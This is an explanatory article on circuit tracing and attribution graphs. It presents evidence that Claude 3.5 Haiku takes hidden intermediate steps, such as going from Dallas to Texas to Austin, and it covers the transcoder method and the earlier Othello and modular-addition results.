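# Circuit-tracing evidence that production language models reason in hidden steps and plan ahead

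## The retrieval view of language models and the evidence from small networks

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for finding which internal steps lead a neural network from an input to a particular output. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's publicly available language models at the time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the model often goes through intermediate steps that never appear in its text, and that it sometimes represents a rhyming word internally before it writes the line that ends with it. They traced these steps with attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's internal parts influence one another on a single prompt.

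The findings bear on a dispute about how language models produce right answers. Some researchers hold that a model recalls and blends patterns from its training text. Others hold that training also builds procedures, which are sequences of internal steps that work on inputs absent from that text. Before 2025, the clearest examples of such procedures came from small networks trained on a single task. It was much harder to tell whether production models, the large language models that companies deploy to the public, contained anything similar.

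### How a language model produces a word

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, so the vector at "capital" can take in information from the vector at "Dallas". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

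Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. If x₀ is the starting vector, a one-layer transformer computes x₁ = x₀ + attention(x₀) and then x₂ = x₁ + MLP(x₁). A larger model repeats these two steps dozens of times. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from the high-scoring ones. One run through the layers, from the text so far to these scores, is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model appends each chosen token to the text and runs another forward pass.

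An intermediate result can therefore appear in a model's written output or only in its hidden activity. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may write "Dallas is in Texas" before answering, which is chain-of-thought reasoning. It may also output "Austin" at once, in which case any step through Texas has to take place in the residual stream during the forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues mean the latter when they write that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons "in its head". In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for planning, which they call explicit when the plan is part of the output and implicit when it exists only in hidden activity.

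A model's written reasoning is poor evidence about its hidden reasoning, so finding out what a forward pass computes requires examining the forward pass directly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), one laboratory replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task.

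### The retrieval view

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has worked on automated planning for decades, runs the laboratory and is a prominent proponent of the retrieval view. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes language models as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, using statistics of which words follow which. On this account, a language model performs "universal approximate retrieval", reconstructing a likely completion word by word from a mix of many sources. It does not look up stored sentences, and it cannot guarantee to reproduce even a text it has memorised. A model that mixes sources this way should sometimes write things nobody has written before, so new text is no objection to the view, and it should also make confident errors.

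One argument for the retrieval view rests on the fact that a forward pass has the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) conclude in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a system which takes constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is a yes/no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No algorithm can settle every question of this kind in finite time, yet a language model answers as quickly as it would any other question. They argue that the model must be guessing, and that the difficulty of a problem should not affect how it guesses.

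The experimental argument comes from Blocks World, a standard planning exercise in which a program rearranges stacks of coloured blocks. Given one worked example, GPT-4 produced a correct plan for 206 of 600 problems. The researchers then disguised the problems by giving actions such as picking up a block names like "attack" and "feast", without changing the logic, and GPT-4 solved 26. Without a worked example, the disguise reduced GPT-4's score from 210 to 1 and Claude 3 Opus's from 356 to 0. Such renaming does not affect conventional planning programs. In a preliminary test that Kambhampati presented in a talk (*Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, 2024), all five human participants solved the disguised problem they received.

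These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. The drop shows that the models relied heavily on familiar words, but not how they used those words when they were present.

Kambhampati still holds a milder form of this view after two years of rapid progress. He told Quanta Magazine that current reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching, and that "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm". He does not dispute what they achieve. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, he said that "we are in wondrous times". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said of the same result that the model reasons as a human would. Both accept the proof, so its correctness cannot settle their disagreement about how the model found it.

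Evidence from inside the model might settle the question, at least for simple tasks, if the retrieval view makes predictions about what is there. Kambhampati's papers are about planning problems and do not discuss the three tasks central to the circuit-tracing work, so the predictions have to be inferred from his view. In the two-fact question, the words "Dallas", "state" and "capital" often occur near "Austin" in text, so a model that retrieves could go straight from those words to the answer, which Lindsey and colleagues call a shortcut. A representation of Texas might still be active inside the model as a by-product, but changing it should not change the answer.

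On the retrieval view, a model would improvise a rhyming couplet. It would write the second line one plausible word after another and choose a rhyming word only at the end, so nothing in its internal state at the start of the line should determine the last word. For a sum such as 36 + 59, it would recall the answer from text or blend the answers to similar sums, so we would not expect to find internal parts that do the same piece of arithmetic for many different pairs of numbers.

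The argument from constant time supports these predictions only weakly. A fixed number of layers rules out an open-ended search, but a few dozen layers could easily be enough for two recalls in a row or the addition of two short numbers. Maar and colleagues make a similar point about planning, that a model with no general ability to plan may still plan far enough ahead to reach a rhyme. The fact that a model has no memory apart from the text also adds little support. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, observe that when a model writes "aha", its next forward pass differs from the previous one only by that one extra token. This is right about the network's input, but the layers may still compute a good deal from that input that the text does not state, including a word several places ahead.

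On a looser reading, Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin are two successive retrievals. This reading is hard to refute because it is compatible with nearly all the claims of the opposing view. The strict reading, in which the model goes from question to answer in one direct step, is the one an experiment can test.

### Modular addition and Othello

Two results from 2022 and 2023 became standard evidence against the retrieval view. They are now of historical interest, but later work adopted their standards of proof.

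Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is addition on a clock with 113 hours: 100 + 50 gives 37. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, much as the retrieval view would lead one to expect. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. By then the network was representing each number as an angle on a circle and adding the angles with the trigonometric identity

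cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then scored each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. Other candidates can come close at any single value of w, so the network used five values at once, and their waves reinforce one another only at the right answer. When the researchers deleted any of the five frequencies from the output, the error rose sharply. When they deleted everything else, the error fell by 70 per cent.

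The other evidence comes from Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million random but legal games of the board game Othello. The training data were bare lists of moves, without the board or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. This rose to just 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed from training every game with one of the four possible openings. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues from this result that the network is not a look-up table, because a table would have had no entries for the removed games.

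Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to work out the state of each square, and the best were wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares. In the decisive test, they edited the activity so that a probe registered a changed square, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit, and the method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Neel Nanda and collaborators later found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that the network stores each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black or white, and that this state can be edited simply by adding a vector.

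Both results are less tidy than their reputations suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same addition task, though it also proposes an abstract algorithm common to them. A 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that Othello-GPT works out the board from many independent rules, each covering a small area. The report's best guess was that no single compact algorithm underlies these rules. Computing the board this way is still more than recalling move sequences.

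### The small-model objection

Even if both results are correct as reported, they are far from establishing the same thing about a production model. The argument that they do not carry over is as follows.

- **Narrow task.** Each network learned one task with exact rules. Production models learn from general text.
- **Synthetic data.** A program generated the training examples. People wrote most of the text that production models learn from, for purposes of their own.
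- **Near-perfect training.** Training continued until the networks made almost no errors. No language model comes close to predicting ordinary text perfectly.
- **Small size.** The networks had one layer and eight layers, and far fewer parameters than a production model.
- **Conclusion.** Procedures found in such networks do not show that production models use procedures.

The conclusion leaves open the possibility that production models do use them. Much of the argument comes from the researchers who did the original work. Nanda and colleagues caution that they studied small transformers on a simple task solved by a single circuit, whereas larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. Li and colleagues leave for future work whether their findings extend to models trained on natural language. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tried with collaborators to disprove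 the later Othello result, but they failed, and the result impressed her. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she still judges that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models is missing, because the existing evidence comes from narrow domains and may reflect large collections of heuristics.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) supports the point about synthetic data by comparing Othello-GPT with a second network that Li and colleagues had trained on real championship games. The two look similar on the usual tests. But when the experimenters force a game away from the moves the network prefers, the network trained on synthetic games keeps playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games fails immediately. The second network seems to have learned less of the game's structure from real games. Quantity may explain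 part of the gap, though, since it was trained on about 140,000 games and Othello-GPT on 20 million.

After reaching near-perfect performance on its training data, the addition network needed thousands more passes over the same few thousand examples, under a constant penalty on large weights, before it dropped its memorised answers. Without that penalty or something like it, the general method never appeared. It is fair to doubt that a model trained on the open web meets comparable conditions for any particular skill.

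To answer the objection, researchers would need to study a publicly deployed model trained on general text, with no special training for the experiment. They would have to find an intermediate result inside it that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's output so far. Changing that result inside the model would have to change the output in the way the supposed procedure implies, much as editing a square inside the Othello model changed which moves it treated as legal. The same internal parts should also do the same job on many different inputs, since otherwise the finding might apply only to one familiar sentence. Retraining the model with a quarter of its subject matter missing, a test that worked for Othello, is hardly practical for a production model because it would be so expensive, so more of the evidence has to come from experiments on the model's internal activity.

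Most of the evidence of this kind concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight model. As of December 2026, it is well behind the systems in use, but it was a commercial product trained on general text, the kind of model that the objection contrasts with small networks. Anthropic has not published its weights, so outside researchers cannot reproduce the findings on the model itself, as Maar and colleagues point out.

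## How an attribution graph is built and tested

An attribution graph is only useful if a person can understand its parts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method that produced the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train a second network to imitate the MLP layers, which are the hardest part of a model to read. They then calculate how the parts of this imitation affect one another on a single prompt, and test the result with experiments on the original model.

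### From neurons to features

Neurons are hard to use as the parts of such a diagram because most are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that neurons are often slightly active, so it is hard to tell when one is really responding. The likely cause of polysemanticity is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

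Researchers get around this by training an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activity using many more units, often at least 32 times as many as there are numbers in the activity vector. Training allows only a few units to be active at once. With so many units available, a unit can specialise in one recognisable concept. Researchers call such units features. The most common auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder, is trained to reproduce the activity at one point in the model. Its features help to show what the model represents at that point, but not how the next MLP layer uses it. To follow a feature through that layer, a researcher would have to account for a huge number of neurons, each with its own threshold, and the answer would hold for only one input.

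A transcoder takes in what an MLP layer takes in and predicts what the layer puts out, so it imitates the computation itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a separate one for each layer they studied, using the formulas

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here x is the vector entering the MLP layer, z is the list of feature activations, and TC(x) is the predicted output. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constant offsets b_enc and b_dec. Each feature has an encoder vector (its row of W_enc), which determines what activates it. It also has a decoder vector (its column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the layer's real output, plus a penalty proportional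 to the sum of the activations.

This makes the connection between two features easy to calculate. Leaving attention aside, the contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer is

z_i × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j),

where the dot stands for the inner product of the two vectors. The activation z_i changes from prompt to prompt, while the inner product depends only on the trained weights. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues started from one feature, kept the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeated the step on those.

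Researchers tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In one test, they inspected 50 transcoder features and 50 sparse-autoencoder features from the same layer without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse-autoencoder features. The sample is small, but it suggests that transcoder features are no harder to interpret than sparse-autoencoder features.

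### The cross-layer transcoder

When every layer has its own transcoder, the same concept tends to appear in layer after layer. One reason, according to Ameisen and colleagues, is that in many models the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, so older information fades unless later layers amplify it. Each amplification appears as another feature, and the graph fills up with near-copies.

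Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder, which can replace such a chain with one feature. The feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. On one analogy prompt, this shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3, but the merging can also erase steps that the original model takes.

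The encoder computes the feature activations at each layer:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ).

The superscript ℓ is the layer number, not a power. The vector x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, W_enc^ℓ is the encoder matrix for that layer, and a^ℓ is the resulting list of activations. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The transcoder then reconstructs each MLP output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

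ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ.

Here ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP output y^ℓ, and W_dec^(1→ℓ) is the decoder matrix that maps features from layer 1 to the output of layer ℓ. A feature therefore has a separate decoder vector for every layer it contributes to.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the imitation is from the original:

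L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖².

The bars denote the length of a vector, and Σ_ℓ means a sum over all layers. The sparsity loss discourages the transcoder from using many features at once:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ).

The inner sum runs over the N features in a layer. The activation of feature i is a_i^ℓ, and W_dec,i^ℓ is all of its decoder vectors joined end to end. The researchers choose the constants λ, which sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and c, which sets how quickly the penalty rises. The function tanh starts at zero and levels off at one, so the penalty barely increases when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active features. Multiplying the activation by the length of the decoder vectors prevents a feature from avoiding the penalty by combining a tiny activation with a huge decoder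 vector.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. On average, about 235 of its features are active at each token.

Features have no labels after training, so researchers label each one by looking at the passages of text that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and those in late layers often make a particular word more likely, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so researchers may also have to look at which other features they connect to.

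### The local replacement model

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's reconstructions for all the MLP outputs. It keeps the original attention layers and runs like any other language model. But small errors in one layer disturb the next, and in an 18-layer research model the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Explaining the replacement model's answer might therefore mean explaining a different answer from the one the original model gave.

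Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model specific to one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record three things, and treat them as constants.

- **Errors.** At each layer and token position, they record the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction, and add it back. In the graph these differences appear as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation of their own.
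- **Attention patterns.** These are the numbers that determine how much each token position takes from every earlier position.
- **Normalisation denominators.** Before a layer processes a vector, a transformer usually rescales it by dividing by a measure of its overall size.

With these constants in place, the local model reproduces all of the original's activations and output scores on that prompt exactly.

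Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators also makes the interactions between features linear, so separate contributions add up and doubling one doubles its effect. Attention is normally nonlinear because the vectors both carry the information that moves between positions and determine how much of it moves. With the attention pattern frozen, an attention layer only multiplies each vector by constants and adds the results. Normalisation is nonlinear because its denominator depends on the vector, and freezing the denominator turns it into division by a constant. Features and error terms have replaced the MLP neurons, which were the other source of nonlinearity. This leaves only multiplication by constants and addition between one feature's output and a later feature's input, and the only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's own threshold.

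Freezing the attention patterns leaves some circuits out of the graph, because a frozen pattern accounts for what information moved between positions but not for why the model moved it. The local model may also work by different steps than the original, even though the two match exactly on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a complicated function at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

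### Edges and total influence

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. The open-source version of the method includes as many output tokens as it takes to cover 95 per cent of the model's probability, up to a maximum of ten. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them in the local replacement model. The strength adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether the route stays at one token position or passes through attention. A positive edge raises the target and a negative edge lowers it. Because everything is linear, the incoming edges of a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Software finds all the edges into one target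 with a single backward pass, which starts at the target's encoder vector and works back through the frozen model.

In one of the paper's examples, the 18-layer research model is given the name of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and continues with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, and these support features that promote "DAG" as a whole. The graph shows almost no influence from "National" on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly through the attention patterns, where the graph cannot show its effect.

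Many nodes affect the output only through other nodes, so direct edges are a poor guide to importance. To measure total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source. A holds the one-step paths, A² the two-step paths, and so on, and the sum over paths of every length is

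B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^−1 − I,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series comes to an end because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can be longer than the network is deep.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an output receives edges of 2.5 from a middle feature, −1.5 from a second feature and 1.0 directly from the first input. The absolute values add up to 5, so dividing each by 5 gives rescaled weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the first input drives the middle feature, and only a second input drives the second feature, so each of those edges has a rescaled weight of 1.

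| Node | Direct influence on the output | Influence through a feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.2 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Middle feature | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second feature | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Second input | 0 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first input has the largest total influence, 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, although its direct edge to the output is weaker than either feature's. The totals for the two inputs add up to 1 because all influence in this example starts with one of them. The second feature lowers the output's score, but its influence of 0.3 is positive because the calculation discards signs. High influence therefore means that a node mattered, and only the original edges show in which direction.

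A graph covers one prompt, so it cannot show on its own that the same parts do the same job on other inputs, which an answer to the small-model objection would require. But part of each connection, the route that stays at one token position and passes through no attention layer, has the same strength on every prompt, like the inner product in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula. Ameisen and colleagues call these strengths virtual weights and tried to read general circuits from them. Many of the largest virtual weights made no sense, because millions of features share the residual stream and even pairs that are never active together can have a large weight. The weights became much easier to interpret when the researchers looked only at features active on a narrow task, such as two-digit addition.

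### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by ranking the nodes by their total influence on the output and keeping the top nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of that influence. They then keep the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the influence in the pruned graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand, and the choice greatly affects the graph. For another acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95 per cent left 236 nodes, 80 per cent left 55, and 70 per cent left 27.

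A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many of which do nearly the same thing. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. The researchers group them into a supernode and treat it as one unit. The simple diagrams in published case studies show supernodes.

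Grouping is necessary because the features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and each feature that promotes "during" was active on only some of the prompts. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled every case, so people do it by hand and decide which similarities matter.

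Researchers could adjust the groups until the graph seemed to support the explanation they wanted. Lindsey and colleagues fix their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they can't fit the groups to the experimental results. However, the groups still depend on how they interpret the graph.

### Interventions in the original model

Since the graph describes the local replacement model, its paths are hypotheses about the original. The test is to change a feature's activity inside the original model and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. With a per-layer transcoder this is simple. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of open models, gives the formula

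Δ = W_dec(z′ − z),

where z is the original list of activations and z′ is a copy in which the researcher has, for example, set one feature to zero. Adding Δ to the MLP layer's output removes that feature's contribution and leaves the rest of the output as it was.

A cross-layer feature is harder to change because it contributes to many layers. Suppose a researcher alters its contributions to layers 2 and 3 as the model runs. The original MLP in layer 3 responds to the change in layer 2, so it may already produce part of the change in layer 3, and that part would then count twice.

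Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range should be after the change, and fix the outputs at those values. Only the layers after the range can respond to the change. The attention patterns are kept from the unaltered run.

Some of the agreement between such an experiment and the graph is guaranteed by how the graph is built. Suppose feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C makes a certain word more likely. If a researcher suppresses A and holds the MLP outputs fixed up to the layer where B takes its input, B loses A's contribution. That contribution travels through the same fixed weights that were used to calculate the edge from A to B, so B's activation must fall by the same arithmetic that produced the graph.

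The effects on C and on the word are a real test because they depend on layers where the original MLPs run freely. Lindsey and colleagues say the prediction could fail there if mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the effect, or if the chain from B to C does not exist in the original model. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

In the acronym example, the researchers reversed the sign of every activation in a supernode. Doing this to the features for one of the three words weakened the features for that word's first letter. Doing it for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that promote "DA". The prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" provides a more telling test. Its graph has two parallel paths to "basketball", one from the name and the other from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing the supernode for either the name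 or the sport had a large effect on the output but a much smaller effect on the other supernode. This supports the parallel paths in the graph, because suppressing the earlier stage of a single chain should have weakened the later one.

The experimenters also choose how strongly to change a feature and in which layers. Setting a feature to zero is often too weak to change the output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. In the acronym example, reversing the one feature that promotes "A" as the second letter barely affected the answer, and the effect appeared only at minus five times the normal value. They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. These results are good evidence of which features affect which outputs and in what direction, but much weaker evidence of how large each effect is when the model runs normally.

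Iterative patching, an alternative to constrained patching, recalculates the features inside the range as the change spreads. This captures knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but the activity has to be encoded and decoded again at each layer, and the errors accumulate.

### Tools for repeating the method

Outside researchers can apply the method to models with published weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library, circuit-tracer, which members of the company's fellowship programme developed with Decode Research. The library computes the graph for a prompt, prunes it, displays it for labelling and grouping, and runs interventions. It works with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Hanna and colleagues used it to reproduce the Dallas result in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

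Building a graph takes little computation once someone has trained the transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that a graph takes seconds for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. A free online notebook is enough for Gemma 2 2B. The range of models has grown since the release. In 2026, the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, listed Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model.

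People can build the graphs without writing code on the website Neuronpedia. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes how users can group features on the page and then suppress a group or add a feature from outside the graph. At the time, prompts were limited to 64 tokens. In 2026 Neuronpedia added a version that also traces attention.

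Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations report in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025) that the research group EleutherAI and the company Goodfire each wrote their own implementation instead of using Anthropic's code. The replications reproduced many of the original findings, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain them. The replications also had gaps and uninterpretable parts, and the mechanisms found in small models were often less striking than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By the time of the paper, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

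Training the cross-layer transcoder takes the most compute, because each feature needs a decoder vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For 5 million features and a 9-billion-parameter model, they estimate about 3,800 hours.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide an open library for this step, *CLT-Forge*. It divides the features among several chips and compresses the stored model activity, which reduced the storage for one run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The team trained a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100s. The transcoder has about a million features, was trained on 300 million tokens, and is far smaller than the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For larger open models, outside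 researchers mostly rely on per-layer transcoders, which take less compute to train but give longer paths through the graph.

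## Two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", to which it assigns a 98 per cent probability. A person would first identify the state as Texas, which the prompt never mentions. Researchers call such an unstated middle item a bridge entity. Lindsey and colleagues used the prompt to test whether the model also goes through Texas or takes a shortcut, perhaps because it memorised the ending of a similar sentence during training, and they found both routes in its attribution graph.

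### The supernodes and the paths between them

The simplified graph has six supernodes. "Dallas", "state" and "capital" represent words in the prompt, and "Texas" represents the bridge entity. "Say a capital" and "say Austin" contain output features, which the researchers recognise mainly by the tokens they make more likely.

Each supernode combines features that differ in detail. Four of the "capital" features respond most strongly to the English word, while another responds to words for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The "Texas" features cover various subjects connected with the state, including its law and government, and none is specific to one city. In the "say a capital" group, one feature promotes the capitals of US states and another mainly promotes national capitals. One of the "say Austin" features is active on landmarks in central Texas and could arguably have gone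 under "Texas", but the researchersAssigned it to "say Austin" because "Austin" is the token it promotes most.

These are the main paths in the graph:

- "Dallas" activates "Texas", with some help from "state".
- "Capital" activates "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote the output "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin".
- "Dallas" also activates "say Austin" directly. This is the shortcut.

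The shortcut and the path through Texas both raise the score of "Austin", an arrangement biologists call a coherent feedforward loop. Lindsey and colleagues often saw parallel routes of different lengths in their graphs. They also noticed a late-layer feature that becomes active just before "Austin" and lowers its score. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

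### Suppressing one supernode at a time

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one supernode at a time in the original model, setting its features to −2 times their normal values.

| Suppressed supernode | Model's output |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" 98% |
| Dallas | "Albany" 34%, "Sacramento" 33% |
| Capital | "Texas" 66% |
| Say a capital | "Texas" 76%, "Austin" 1% |
| Texas | No clear answer, "Austin" 6% |
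| State | "Austin" 91% |

Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" to zero but left "say a capital" largely intact, and the model output an incorrect state capital. When "capital" was suppressed instead, "say a capital" and "say Austin" almost disappeared, "Texas" stayed largely unchanged, and the model output "Texas" rather than its capital. Simple memorisation of the sentence's ending would not explain why the two interventions produced different kinds of error. The model therefore seems to determine which place the question is about separately from the kind of answer required.

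The shortcut starts from the "Dallas" features, which stayed at their normal level when the researchers suppressed "Texas". The probability of "Austin" still fell from 98 to 6 per cent, so the shortcut could not sustain the answer under these conditions. But setting the "Texas" features to a negative value inhibits everything they normally promote, including "Austin", rather than only removing their support. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much the shortcut contributes when the model runs normally, or whether it would be enough if the "Texas" features were merely absent.

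### Replacing Texas with another place

Suppression shows that the model's answer depends on the "Texas" features, but damaging any necessary part of a network can make its answer wrong. If the rest of the model uses these features to identify the state, replacing them with another state's features should make the model output that state's capital.

Lindsey and colleagues took "California" features from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". The graph for this prompt had the same structure as the Dallas graph, with "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento" in place of "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and injected the "California" features at double strength. The model gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97 per cent, although the prompt still named Dallas.

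They did the same with features from four other prompts, including one about the empire containing Thessaloniki.

| City in the other prompt | Injected features | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
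| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The three places that are not US states needed an injection four times as strong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit that the Dallas prompt activates. This is plausible, since the prompt still asks about a "state" and the features for that word remain active. The step from a place to its capital seems to work best for US states, but it can also work for a province, a country or a former empire if the signal is strong enough. The evidence from these three cases is weaker, because features at eight times their usual strength may affect the model in ways that never occur in normal use. The 93 per cent for Constantinople and the 78 per cent for Atlanta are also not comparable, because the injections differed in strength.

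When the researchers suppressed the "capital" features and left the "Texas" features in place, the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin". At least for Texas, the state's features were not enough to produce the name of its capital without the "capital" features. This makes it less likely that the injected California features promoted "Sacramento" by themselves, just because texts about California often mention it.

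### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

Lindsey and colleagues found another unstated middle concept when the model answered a medical question. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The user wants to know which one other symptom to ask about, and the model replies "visual disturbances". Its other leading candidate was "proteinuria" (excess protein in the urine).

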